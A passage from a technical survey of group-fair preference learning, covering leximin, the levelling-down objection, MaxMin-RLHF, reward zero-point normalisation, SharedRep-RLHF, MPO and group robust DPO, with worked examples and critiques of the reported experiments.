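With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the three rows of the capacity table score 44.4, 44.1 and 43.2, so the leximin solution scores best. This objective is convex whenever the group losses are, and it requires one training run instead of one for each round. However, it no longer gives the worst-off group absolute priority. In the two-classifier example, it selects the even mixture, which scores 52.85 against 55. This raises the worst-off group's loss by 0.001 but greatly reduces the second group's. Steeper weights would bring the choice closer to exact leximin, but would also make it more sensitive to small errors.

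Training a separate model for each group would remove the conflict, but the groups could not overlap, the system would need to know each user's group, and small groups could not benefit from data about other groups.

### Leximin since 2025

The 2026 paper *Maximin Relative Improvement* measures the fraction of its possible improvement that each group receives, and recommends using leximin to maximize the lowest fraction, then the second-lowest, and so on. With two groups and a convex problem, maximizing the lower fraction always gives an efficient solution in which the fractions are equal. If one group were behind, moving the model slightly towards that group's own best model would raise the lower fraction. The later steps of leximin are needed with three or more groups, because two groups can be in direct conflict while a third gets less than it could without harming them. Leximin also works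 for utility levels or gains, because it specifies only how to compare groups after the developer has chosen a zero point and a scale.

*Fairly Wired* (2025) is about allocating electricity, but its technique could also be useful in learning. It builds an approximate leximin solution from a series of weighted-sum problems, so any good solver for weighted sums can serve as the main component. An allocation counts as a $(1-\varepsilon)$-approximation if leximin ranks its utilities at least as high as $1-\varepsilon$ times those of any other allocation. This guarantee is weak because any exact max-min allocation with a positive minimum meets it for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, since its lowest utility already exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ times the best possible. In the three-household example, even the wasteful allocation that leaves household 1 without power half the time qualifies. The algorithm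 may do better than its guarantee.

Researchers have also applied leximin to language model policies. Other work uses "lexicographic" for a different ranking rule. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) ranks options by objectives whose order of importance is fixed in advance, so rewards of (5, 5, 2) beat (5, 4, 8). Leximin would choose (5, 4, 8) because its lowest reward is 4, compared with 2 for the other option.

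### The levelling-down objection

Many fairness methods require a model to perform equally well for every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that such methods often reach equality by making the better-served groups worse off without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. In an extreme case from US law, officials in Jackson, Mississippi, shut all of the city's public pools when they were told to end segregation there.

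Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can still meet an equality constraint by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Black patients gain nothing from this, and the system misses more cancers among white patients.

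This happens because a rule that two groups must have the same detection rate can be met at many different rates, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to raise one group's and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both cases the better-served group's results fell as the other group's rose. They concede that this alone does not establish levelling down, because some of the loss might have been necessary for the gain.

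Experiments on max-min fairness show more clearly that making groups more equal can hurt some groups without helping the worst off. On COMPAS, the max-min model in *Minimax Group Fairness* had group errors between about 0.295 and 0.325, while a model trained for equal errors had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. In the intensive-care test, Martinez and colleagues also adjusted their classifier afterwards to make the groups' accuracies more equal. This lowered the average accuracy over the eight groups from 78.3% to 72.3%, and the worst group's accuracy from 72.6% to 72.0%.

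Such results are possible because a max-min model is never worse for any group than an equal-error model from the same class. If every group has an error of $e$ under the equal-error model, the highest group error under the max-min model is at most $e$, so no group has an error above $e$.

The objection therefore applies differently to the three approaches. The table compares two equal outcomes with (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the leximin solution from the capacity example.

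| Alternative | Equality constraint | Max-min | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | Better | Tied | Worse |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Better | Worse | Worse |

The levelling-down objection applies fully to equality constraints. Max-min never prefers levelling down, but it can permit it as long as the worst-off group does not lose. Leximin always rejects it. A separate objection to both max-min and leximin is that they may require a well-served group to give up a great deal for a very small gain to a worse-off group, which is not levelling down because somebody benefits.

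Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. Benton County in Oregon, for example, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's courts had ruled on same-sex marriage, to support the couples who were excluded. Levelling down can also help when people compete for something scarce, because an advantage for one group then harms another. A group's own loss is then a poor measure of its utility, and a developer should correct the measure before choosing a fairness rule. This argument does not apply to cancer detection, because finding a cancer in one patient does not prevent doctors from finding one in another.

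They propose replacing equality with minimum rates, such as a share of cancers that the system must detect in every group, and maximizing accuracy subject to those minimums. This has the same form as the capped problem in *Minimax Group Fairness*, except that the cap now represents the acceptable level of harm. No available model can meet a cap below the max-min value, so a developer can solve the max-min problem first to find out how strict the minimum can be.

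## MaxMin-RLHF: one language model for annotators who disagree

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model of ordinary RLHF with one for each group of annotators, and trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

### What one reward model learns from a divided population

Let $P_g(y \succ y')$ be the chance that a member of group $g$ prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and $p_g$ the group's share of the comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a pooled reward model tries to reproduce the weighted average of the groups' choices:

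$$P_{\text{pooled}}(y \succ y') = \sum_g p_g\, P_g(y \succ y')$$

Suppose the majority prefers a detailed answer to a short one 90% of the time, the minority prefers it 10% of the time, and the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons. The pooled probability of preferring the detailed answer is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward lead of 1.05 points. A reward model fitted to the minority alone would give the short answer a lead of 2.20 points.

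With more than two responses, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the averaged probabilities. The ranking that Halpern and colleagues derive for the ideal case, by each response's chance of beating a random alternative, still holds. It follows because, at the best-fitting scores, the predicted average win rate of each response equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P_{\text{pooled}}(y \succ y')\big]$$

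Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $y'$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

Borda scores can favor a compromise. Suppose the majority ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the minority ranks them B, C, D, A. If the majority makes up 60% of annotators, A beats each alternative 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C and D, for an average of 80%, so B gets the highest reward. Once the majority exceeds 75%, A gets the highest reward. With an 80% majority, A averages 80% and B 73%.

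The result also depends on which responses annotators see. With a majority of 80%, adding two near-copies of D raises B's score to 0.84 and leaves A's at 0.80, so B wins although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how badly pooled training serves a group by its alignment gap. Let $F_g(\pi)$ be the group's expected reward under policy $\pi$ minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and let $\pi_g$ be the policy that maximizes it. The alignment gap is the group's regret under the pooled policy, with rewards in place of losses. The theorem gives a lower bound on it:

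$$F_g(\pi_g) - F_g(\pi_{\text{pooled}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,c^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon_g\,(1 - p_g)$$

In words, pooled training leaves a distinctive group worse off than a policy of its own would, and the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. The penalty's strength is $c$, while $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants that describe the policy and the features the reward model uses. Distinctiveness compares distances from some other group $j$:

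$$\epsilon_g = \mathrm{TV}(P_g, P_j) - \max_{k \neq g} \mathrm{TV}(P_k, P_j)$$

For a single pair of responses, the total variation distance TV is the difference between two groups' choice probabilities. With two groups the subtracted term is zero, so $\epsilon_g$ is the distance between them, which is 0.8 in the example of detailed and short answers. The factor $1 - p_g$ is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority. Multiplying each by the distance of 0.8 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which are the gaps between the pooled probability of 0.74 and the minority's 0.10 and the majority's 0.90.

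The published bound is somewhat too strong. Its proof squares the distance between the pooled and the group's reward parameters, so $\epsilon_g$ and $1 - p_g$ should also be squared. This makes the guaranteed shortfall smaller but does not change what it depends on. The theorem also does not cover every neglected group. If two minorities have identical preferences, neither is farther from the majority than the other, so $\epsilon_g$ is zero and there is no guaranteed shortfall for either. Merging them into one group would restore the guarantee, although pooled training treats their members the same either way.

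The word "impossibility" can also overstate what the theorem proves, which is a comparison between the pooled policy and a policy made for one group alone. Whenever the groups' best policies differ, any shared policy, including the max-min policy, leaves a gap for at least one group. The theorem does not show how much of that gap a better objective could close.

### Sorting annotators into groups

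Developers rarely know which annotators share a taste, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons. They use expectation-maximization, a standard method for alternating between guessing hidden categories and fitting a model to each:

1. Choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each.
2. For every annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that annotator's choices. Assign the annotator to the reward model with the highest product.
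3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own annotators.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the assignments settle.

Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.108, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster.

A group here is therefore a set of people who make similar choices, whatever their backgrounds. Members of a demographic minority who disagree with one another may end up in different clusters, and the max-min rule then doesn't protect that minority as a group.

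Clustering also needs more than one comparison from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each response wins half the time in both. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and so to pursue an egalitarian objective.

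### Training for the worst-off cluster

With a reward model $r_g$ for every cluster, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The algorithm estimates each cluster's expected reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeats. The penalty is the same for every cluster, so it does not affect which one has the lowest reward. Each step puts all the weight on a single cluster, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in group DRO.

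### Film reviews and simulated annotators

The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons the preferred review was the more positive one, according to an automatic classifier, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive and short ones. This is an easy case for compromise because a short review can be as positive as a long one.

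The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following one-sentence instructions such as preferring responses that an elementary school student could understand, or ones that only a PhD student in the field could. Each group had 40 annotators, 30 of them for training. After four rounds of clustering, the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct groups.

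Chakraborty and colleagues then fitted a single reward model to different mixtures of the two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, so training on it pushes the language model away from what the minority wants. Most of the loss in accuracy already occurs at 2:1.

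Finally, they trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell gives the win rates (%) for the two groups, and the second number is for the group that shrinks to a minority.

| What the two groups want | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert language | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
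| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher under max-min than under pooled training at 10:1. If each prompt yields one independent verdict, a win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. No single comparison is therefore conclusive, but the difference is in the same direction in all three pairs, which is some evidence of a real effect.

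The comparison also appears to change both the training objective and the balance of the data. The paper describes an even split of annotators for the clustering and gives only one max-min result for each pair of groups, so the max-min models seem to have had balanced data, unlike the 10:1 models. Pooled training at 1:1 is therefore the fairer baseline. Max-min beat it in all six comparisons, but by an average of just 2.9 points, and the only large gain was 8 points for expert language.

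The simulated annotators were also unusually easy to sort. Everyone in a group followed the same instruction, the number of clusters matched the number of groups, and the two groups had nearly opposite preferences. The model that simulated the annotators also judged the results. The experiment shows that the procedure can work when distinct groups exist, but human annotators may not divide so neatly.

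### The undetermined zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so $r_g(x,y) + k_g(x)$ fits a group's comparisons exactly as well as $r_g(x,y)$ does, for any function $k_g(x)$ of the prompt. Adding $k_g(x)$ doesn't affect ordinary RLHF but can change the max-min choice.

Suppose a developer is choosing between a reference model and two new models, P and Q, with the expected rewards below. The last column adds 3 to all of group 2's rewards.

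| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 plus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| P | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 7 |

With the original rewards, the lowest reward is 2 under P and 3 under Q, so the max-min rule picks Q. After the addition, group 1 has the lowest reward under every model, so the rule picks P, which gives group 1 the highest reward. The two versions of group 2's reward model predict the same choices, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them.

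In practice, the constant is largely an accident of training. A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by a single neuron that outputs the score. If that neuron has a bias term, the bias cancels in every comparison, so training leaves it at its starting value. Chakraborty and colleagues mention no normalization to correct for this in the paper or its appendix, and they link to no code that might contain one.

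Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to a constant. They assume that rewards are linear in known features, $r_g(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \theta_g \rangle$, and state that this makes comparisons between groups well defined. The assumption fixes each group's constant, but the constant depends on how the features are defined. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to every $\phi(x,y)$ leaves the differences between responses unchanged, so the fitted $\theta_g$ stays the same, but it shifts group $g$'s rewards by $\langle v, \theta_g \rangle$, which can differ between groups.

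The same problem undermines their lemma about which group is worst off. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose best policy, chosen for that group alone, spreads probability most evenly over responses. This cannot hold for rewards in general, because adding 3 to all of one group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing any group's best policy. Their estimate of how much data the max-min objective needs relies on this lemma.

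The alignment gap in the impossibility theorem avoids this problem because a constant added to a group's rewards appears in both of the gap's terms and cancels. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore measure the harm of pooled training as regret but train on reward levels, and the two criteria can lead to different choices of model. If P is the best model for group 1, Q is the best for group 2, and the penalty is negligible, then P has a regret of 0 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, while Q has regrets of 1 and 0. Minimizing the larger regret selects Q, and adding 3 to group 2's rewards does not change that choice.

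### Consistent annotators get wider reward ranges

Comparisons determine the spread of a group's rewards, but that spread reflects how consistently its members choose. If a group picks its favorite of two responses 95% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by 2.94 points, compared with 1 point if it does so 73% of the time. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) draws on economic models of choice in which people differ in sensitivity, meaning how sharply they distinguish between options. A person with utility $v$ and sensitivity $s$ chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(v(y) - v(y'))\big)$. Only the product of sensitivity and utility can be estimated from the comparisons, so a large difference in fitted rewards could come from strong preferences or from careful annotators.

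A group can also seem inconsistent because its members disagree. If 73% of them always choose one response and the rest always choose the other, the group's reward model shows a mild preference for the first, which no member holds.

Whether a wide reward range helps or harms a group depends on the zero point. Suppose the policy gives group 1's favorite response with probability $t$ and group 2's favorite otherwise, and the two responses differ in score by 2.94 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. If each group's zero is its less preferred response, the expected rewards are $2.94t$ and $1 - t$, and the max-min rule equalizes them at $t \approx 0.25$. Group 1, the consistent group, gets its favorite a quarter of the time because even a small probability of that response gives it a large expected reward. If each group's zero is its favorite response instead, the shortfalls are $2.94(1 - t)$ and $t$,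 and equalizing them gives $t \approx 0.75$.

Imai and colleagues treat sensitivity as a random quantity whose distribution they learn from the whole dataset, without group labels. This keeps weakly held preferences from counting as much as strong ones in training, but it does not put the rewards of two groups on one scale. Their measurements on real annotators support the concern behind MaxMin-RLHF. They trained a language model directly on pooled comparisons and measured how strongly it favored the responses chosen by people with different levels of education. In two datasets, the model tended to favor the chosen responses least strongly for the education groups with the fewest comparisons.

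### Subtracting the reference model's reward

The simplest repair measures each group's reward from what the reference model already gives it:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_g(x,y')\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the equal-gains rule with the reference model as the disagreement point. Both terms use the same prompts, so the constant cancels even if it varies from prompt to prompt. In the table of three models, the gains are 3 and 1 for P and 2 and 3 for Q, with or without the added 3, so the rule picks Q both times. The developer only has to score some responses from the reference model for each prompt, which adds little work.

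The fix does not adjust the scale, so the same change still produces larger measured gains for a consistent group. Like excess loss in DoReMi, it also preserves any advantage that one group already has under the reference model.

### Comparing win rates

A second repair replaces rewards with the chance that a group prefers the new model's response to the reference model's:

$$W_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\sigma\big(r_g(x,y) - r_g(x,y')\big)\big]$$

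The constant cancels here too, and every group's win rate lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no change. In the same table, P has win rates of 95% and 73%, and Q has 88% and 95%, so the max-min rule again picks Q. Developers could use an existing algorithm, with each response's chance of beating a random response from the reference model as the reward.

Win rates also limit how much one prompt can count. Suppose a new model raises a group's reward by 10 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on each of four others. The average gain is 1.2, but the average win rate is only about 42%, because the win rate on a prompt can't exceed 100% however large the gain. This cap stops a few extreme scores from hiding a general decline, but it discards information if an extreme score is accurate, for example when the prompt describes a medical emergency.

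Noise is the remaining problem. A group that chooses at random has a 50% win rate against every model. Once all other groups are above 50%, the random group stays the worst off and can dominate training, as the coin-flip client does in federated learning.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by comparing each group's result with the best that group could have. For every group, they find the alternative that its members would most often prefer to the learned policy, and limit the margin by which it wins. This margin is the group's regret, measured in win rates. A group that chooses at random prefers no alternative by any margin, so it doesn't constrain the policy. Because the policy can give different responses to different groups, it can come close to every group's best alternative at once, rather than only improving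 the result of the worst-off group.

The method was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each policy was scored for each group by dividing the group's average rating under its best fixed mixture of coffees by its average rating under the policy, so lower is better. For the worst-off group, the ratio was 1.28 under a method that learns one policy from everyone's comparisons, 1.12 when each coffee was equally likely, and 1.08 under the group-specific policy. The worst-off group therefore fared worse under the single learned policy than it would have with coffees picked at random.

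Win rates are an imperfect guide to welfare. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a sensitivity of 4, the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove for each group approaches about 48% of the best achievable welfare as data accumulate. The guarantee is weaker for more sensitive annotators. At the extreme, an annotator who always picks the better response, even when the difference is tiny, reveals nothing about how much better it is.

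*APPA* (2026), a method for federated RLHF, evaluates each group's alignment on every question with a measure between 0 and 1 instead of a fitted score. It reports the lowest group average alongside the overall average. The scale has the same endpoints for every group, though a score of 0.7 might not mean the same thing for each.

### When the minority is small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to that group's comparisons alone. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the minority's reward model learns from only 100. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Max-min training may then rely mostly on the least reliable reward model.

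Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF produced worse results for smaller minorities, and the minority approached parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

The proposed remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups weigh a common set of $K$ traits differently. Each group's reward parameters are $\theta_g = B w_g$, where the matrix $B$ is fitted to all groups' comparisons and $w_g$ contains group $g$'s trait weights. If responses have $d$ features, each group needs only $K$ parameters of its own instead of $d$. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the group's own share. The bound cannot hold for a group with almost no data, since its weights can only be estimated from its own comparisons,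 but having fewer parameters to estimate should still help.

They tested both methods with simulated preferences on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted short solutions, while the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed by guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards instead of fitted ones gave 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

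| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped small minorities in both tasks. In mathematics it slightly hurt minorities of 15% or more, perhaps because they had enough data for their own reward model and the shared traits only constrained it. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher with a 1% minority than with one of 5% or 10%, which the amount of data cannot explain. Results probably vary between training runs by much more than the reported margins of about 0.003.

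The simulated preferences suited the method because the two groups were designed to want some of the same things. In the review task, for instance, the majority wanted short reviews, and brevity made up 30% of what the minority wanted. A minority that shared few preferences with other groups would gain less from the majority's data.

### Combining separately trained policies

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid training a policy against several reward models at once. Mixing preference optimization (MPO) starts from policies that someone has already trained, one for each set of preferences, and combines them. Wang and colleagues consider normalization crucial for max-min objectives, because if one reward is lower than the others for every response, the policy depends almost entirely on that reward. They use

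$$\tilde r_g(x,y) = r_g(x,y) - c\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_g(x,y')/c}\big]$$

Adding 3 to all of a group's rewards raises both terms by 3, so the constant cancels. The subtracted term is also the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy could achieve for the group on that prompt. A group's result is therefore measured from its own optimum, and a short calculation gives

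$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\tilde r_g(x,y)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_g)$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the alignment gap in the impossibility theorem. MPO therefore minimizes the largest alignment gap, which is the quantity Chakraborty and colleagues used to state the problem. It does this by finding the policy whose greatest distance from any group's own policy is smallest. This measure still does not treat all groups neutrally, because a group that chooses consistently has a policy farther from the other groups' policies and therefore a larger gap.

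The solution is a weighted product of the separate policies:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{w_g}$$

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02, 0.28 and 0.70. With equal weights, the product gives 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, so the response to which both policies give 0.28 becomes the most likely. A plain average would give 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. To find the weights, the algorithm samples prompts and responses from the reference model and adjusts the weights in small steps, with no further reinforcement learning. However, every separate policy must stay in memory while the combined model generates text.

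The derivation also narrows the meaning of the impossibility theorem. The max-min policy is the best policy for a single reward, the sum of the groups' rewards weighted by the adversary's final weights. A single reward can therefore yield a max-min solution. The problem is fitting that reward to pooled comparisons, which weights each group by how much data it supplied.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor) instead of three groups of people. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates (%) against the reference model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reward Soups averages the three separately trained models with equal weights.

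| Method | Weak penalty ($c = 0.1$) | Strong penalty ($c = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MPO did best in both cases, but a difference in training may explain part of its lead over MaxMin-RLHF. The max-min model learned from three publicly available reward models, rescaled to a common mean and spread, while MPO's policies learned directly from the comparison data. The reference model would score 50% against itself, so by the max-min rule on win rates, a developer who used the weak penalty should have kept it rather than release any of the three.

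### Use in released models

The papers on MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF and MPO all report experiments on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and none names a developer that has used a max-min objective for a released model. Common practice may be further from max-min than pooled training. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers of many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. This ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example with four responses, A ranks first once its supporters exceed 50%, whereas under Borda scores they would have to exceed 75%.

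## Group robust preference optimization: equalizing how well each group's choices are fitted

MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by the scores of separate reward models, but people's comparisons don't determine the zero point of those scores. Group robust preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without separate reward models, and measures each group's treatment by how well the model predicts that group's choices. Every group then starts from the same zero point, but some groups can improve much more than others.

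### Direct preference optimization

The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $c$ times the divergence from the reference model. If the policy can take any form, the best one for a reward $r$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/c}}{Z(x)}$$

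$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = c \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c \log Z(x)$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for responses that the policy makes much more likely than the reference model does. $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $y_w$ be the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and

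$$h_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the implied rewards give to the recorded choices:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(c\, h_\pi)\big]$$

Suppose $c = 1$ and training triples the chosen response's probability and divides the rejected response's probability by three. Then $h_\pi = \log 9$, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 90%, and the loss is 0.105.

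### The largest loss over groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to this loss. They add the group's name to each prompt, written $x_g$, and minimize the largest group loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

$D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. They call this version GR-DPO. As in group DRO, an adversary raises the weights of groups with high losses by an exponential rule. The sampling is different, however. Group DRO draws every group equally often, whereas GR-DPO draws comparisons from the whole dataset, so a group with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons comes up in proportion to its size. The update corrects for this:

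$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\!\left(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the comparison drawn. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a training step on that comparison, with the step multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$.

Suppose two groups supply 20% and 80% of the comparisons, so their correction factors are 5 and 1.25. If both groups start with a weight of 0.50, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss of 0.8, one draw from the small group raises its weight to 0.60, while one draw from the large group raises its weight only to 0.52. The large group is drawn four times as often, so at equal losses the two effects balance.

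If training changes only the last layer of the language model, the loss is convex, and the average of the policies from all $T$ steps has a worst-group loss within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest possible. The number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the smallest group's $N/N_g$, which is 5 in the example. Sampling the groups equally often would replace that ratio with the number of groups, 2, but Ramesh and colleagues found sampling by size more numerically stable.

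### Every group starts at log 2

Constants added to a group's rewards cancel in the DPO loss. The loss also starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.693, for every group, whatever its members prefer. This is because $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the reference model, so $h_\pi = 0$ for every comparison and the predicted chance of either choice is one half.

If a group's gain is the amount by which its loss has fallen from that value, then

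$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) \;=\; \log 2 \;-\; \max_\pi \min_g \big(\log 2 - L_g(\pi)\big)$$

GR-DPO is thus the equal-gains rule with the reference model as the disagreement point. To equalize gains, MaxMin-RLHF needs an extra term that subtracts each group's reward under the reference model. GR-DPO doesn't need this term because the disagreement utility is $-\log 2$ for every group, so groups with equal losses also have equal gains.

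These gains are in predicting people's choices, and they can differ from gains in the responses people receive. Suppose there are two possible responses, $c = 1$, and each group always chooses its favorite. The reference model gives group 1 its favorite 90% of the time and group 2 its favorite 10% of the time, but both groups start with a loss of 0.693. If training multiplies the odds of each group's favorite by nine, both losses fall to 0.105. The groups are then equally well served by GR-DPO's measure, although group 1 gets its favorite 98.8% of the time and group 2 only 50% of the time. As with excess loss in DoReMi, the comparison excludes any advantage a group already had under the reference model.

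### Groups that disagree among themselves

If a share $s$ of a group's members choose one response over another, no model can bring the group's loss on that pair below the entropy of the split, $-s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$.

| Members choosing the more popular response | Lowest possible loss | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 |
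| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

Suppose one group's choices split 90 to 10 and another's split 60 to 40. The second group's loss can never fall below 0.673, so that group stays the worst off and can dominate training even after its loss can't be reduced further. The max-min rule would even allow a model to give the first group's popular choice a probability of only 52%, because that group's loss would still be no higher than 0.673. An evenly split group is like the coin-flip client in federated learning.

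More data would not remove this minimum loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy because people are subjective and may judge the same pair differently on another day. Measuring regret instead of loss would subtract each group's entropy, but estimating that entropy would require several members of the group to judge the same pairs.

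### The group's name in the prompt

Because the prompt contains the group's name, the model can give each group a different answer to the same question. This changes the meaning of the max-min rule, as Proposition 2 of Ramesh and colleagues helps to show. They consider applying the rule at the other stage of RLHF, where the rewards are given and the policy has to maximize the lowest group's reward minus the penalty:

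$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_g,y)\big] - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

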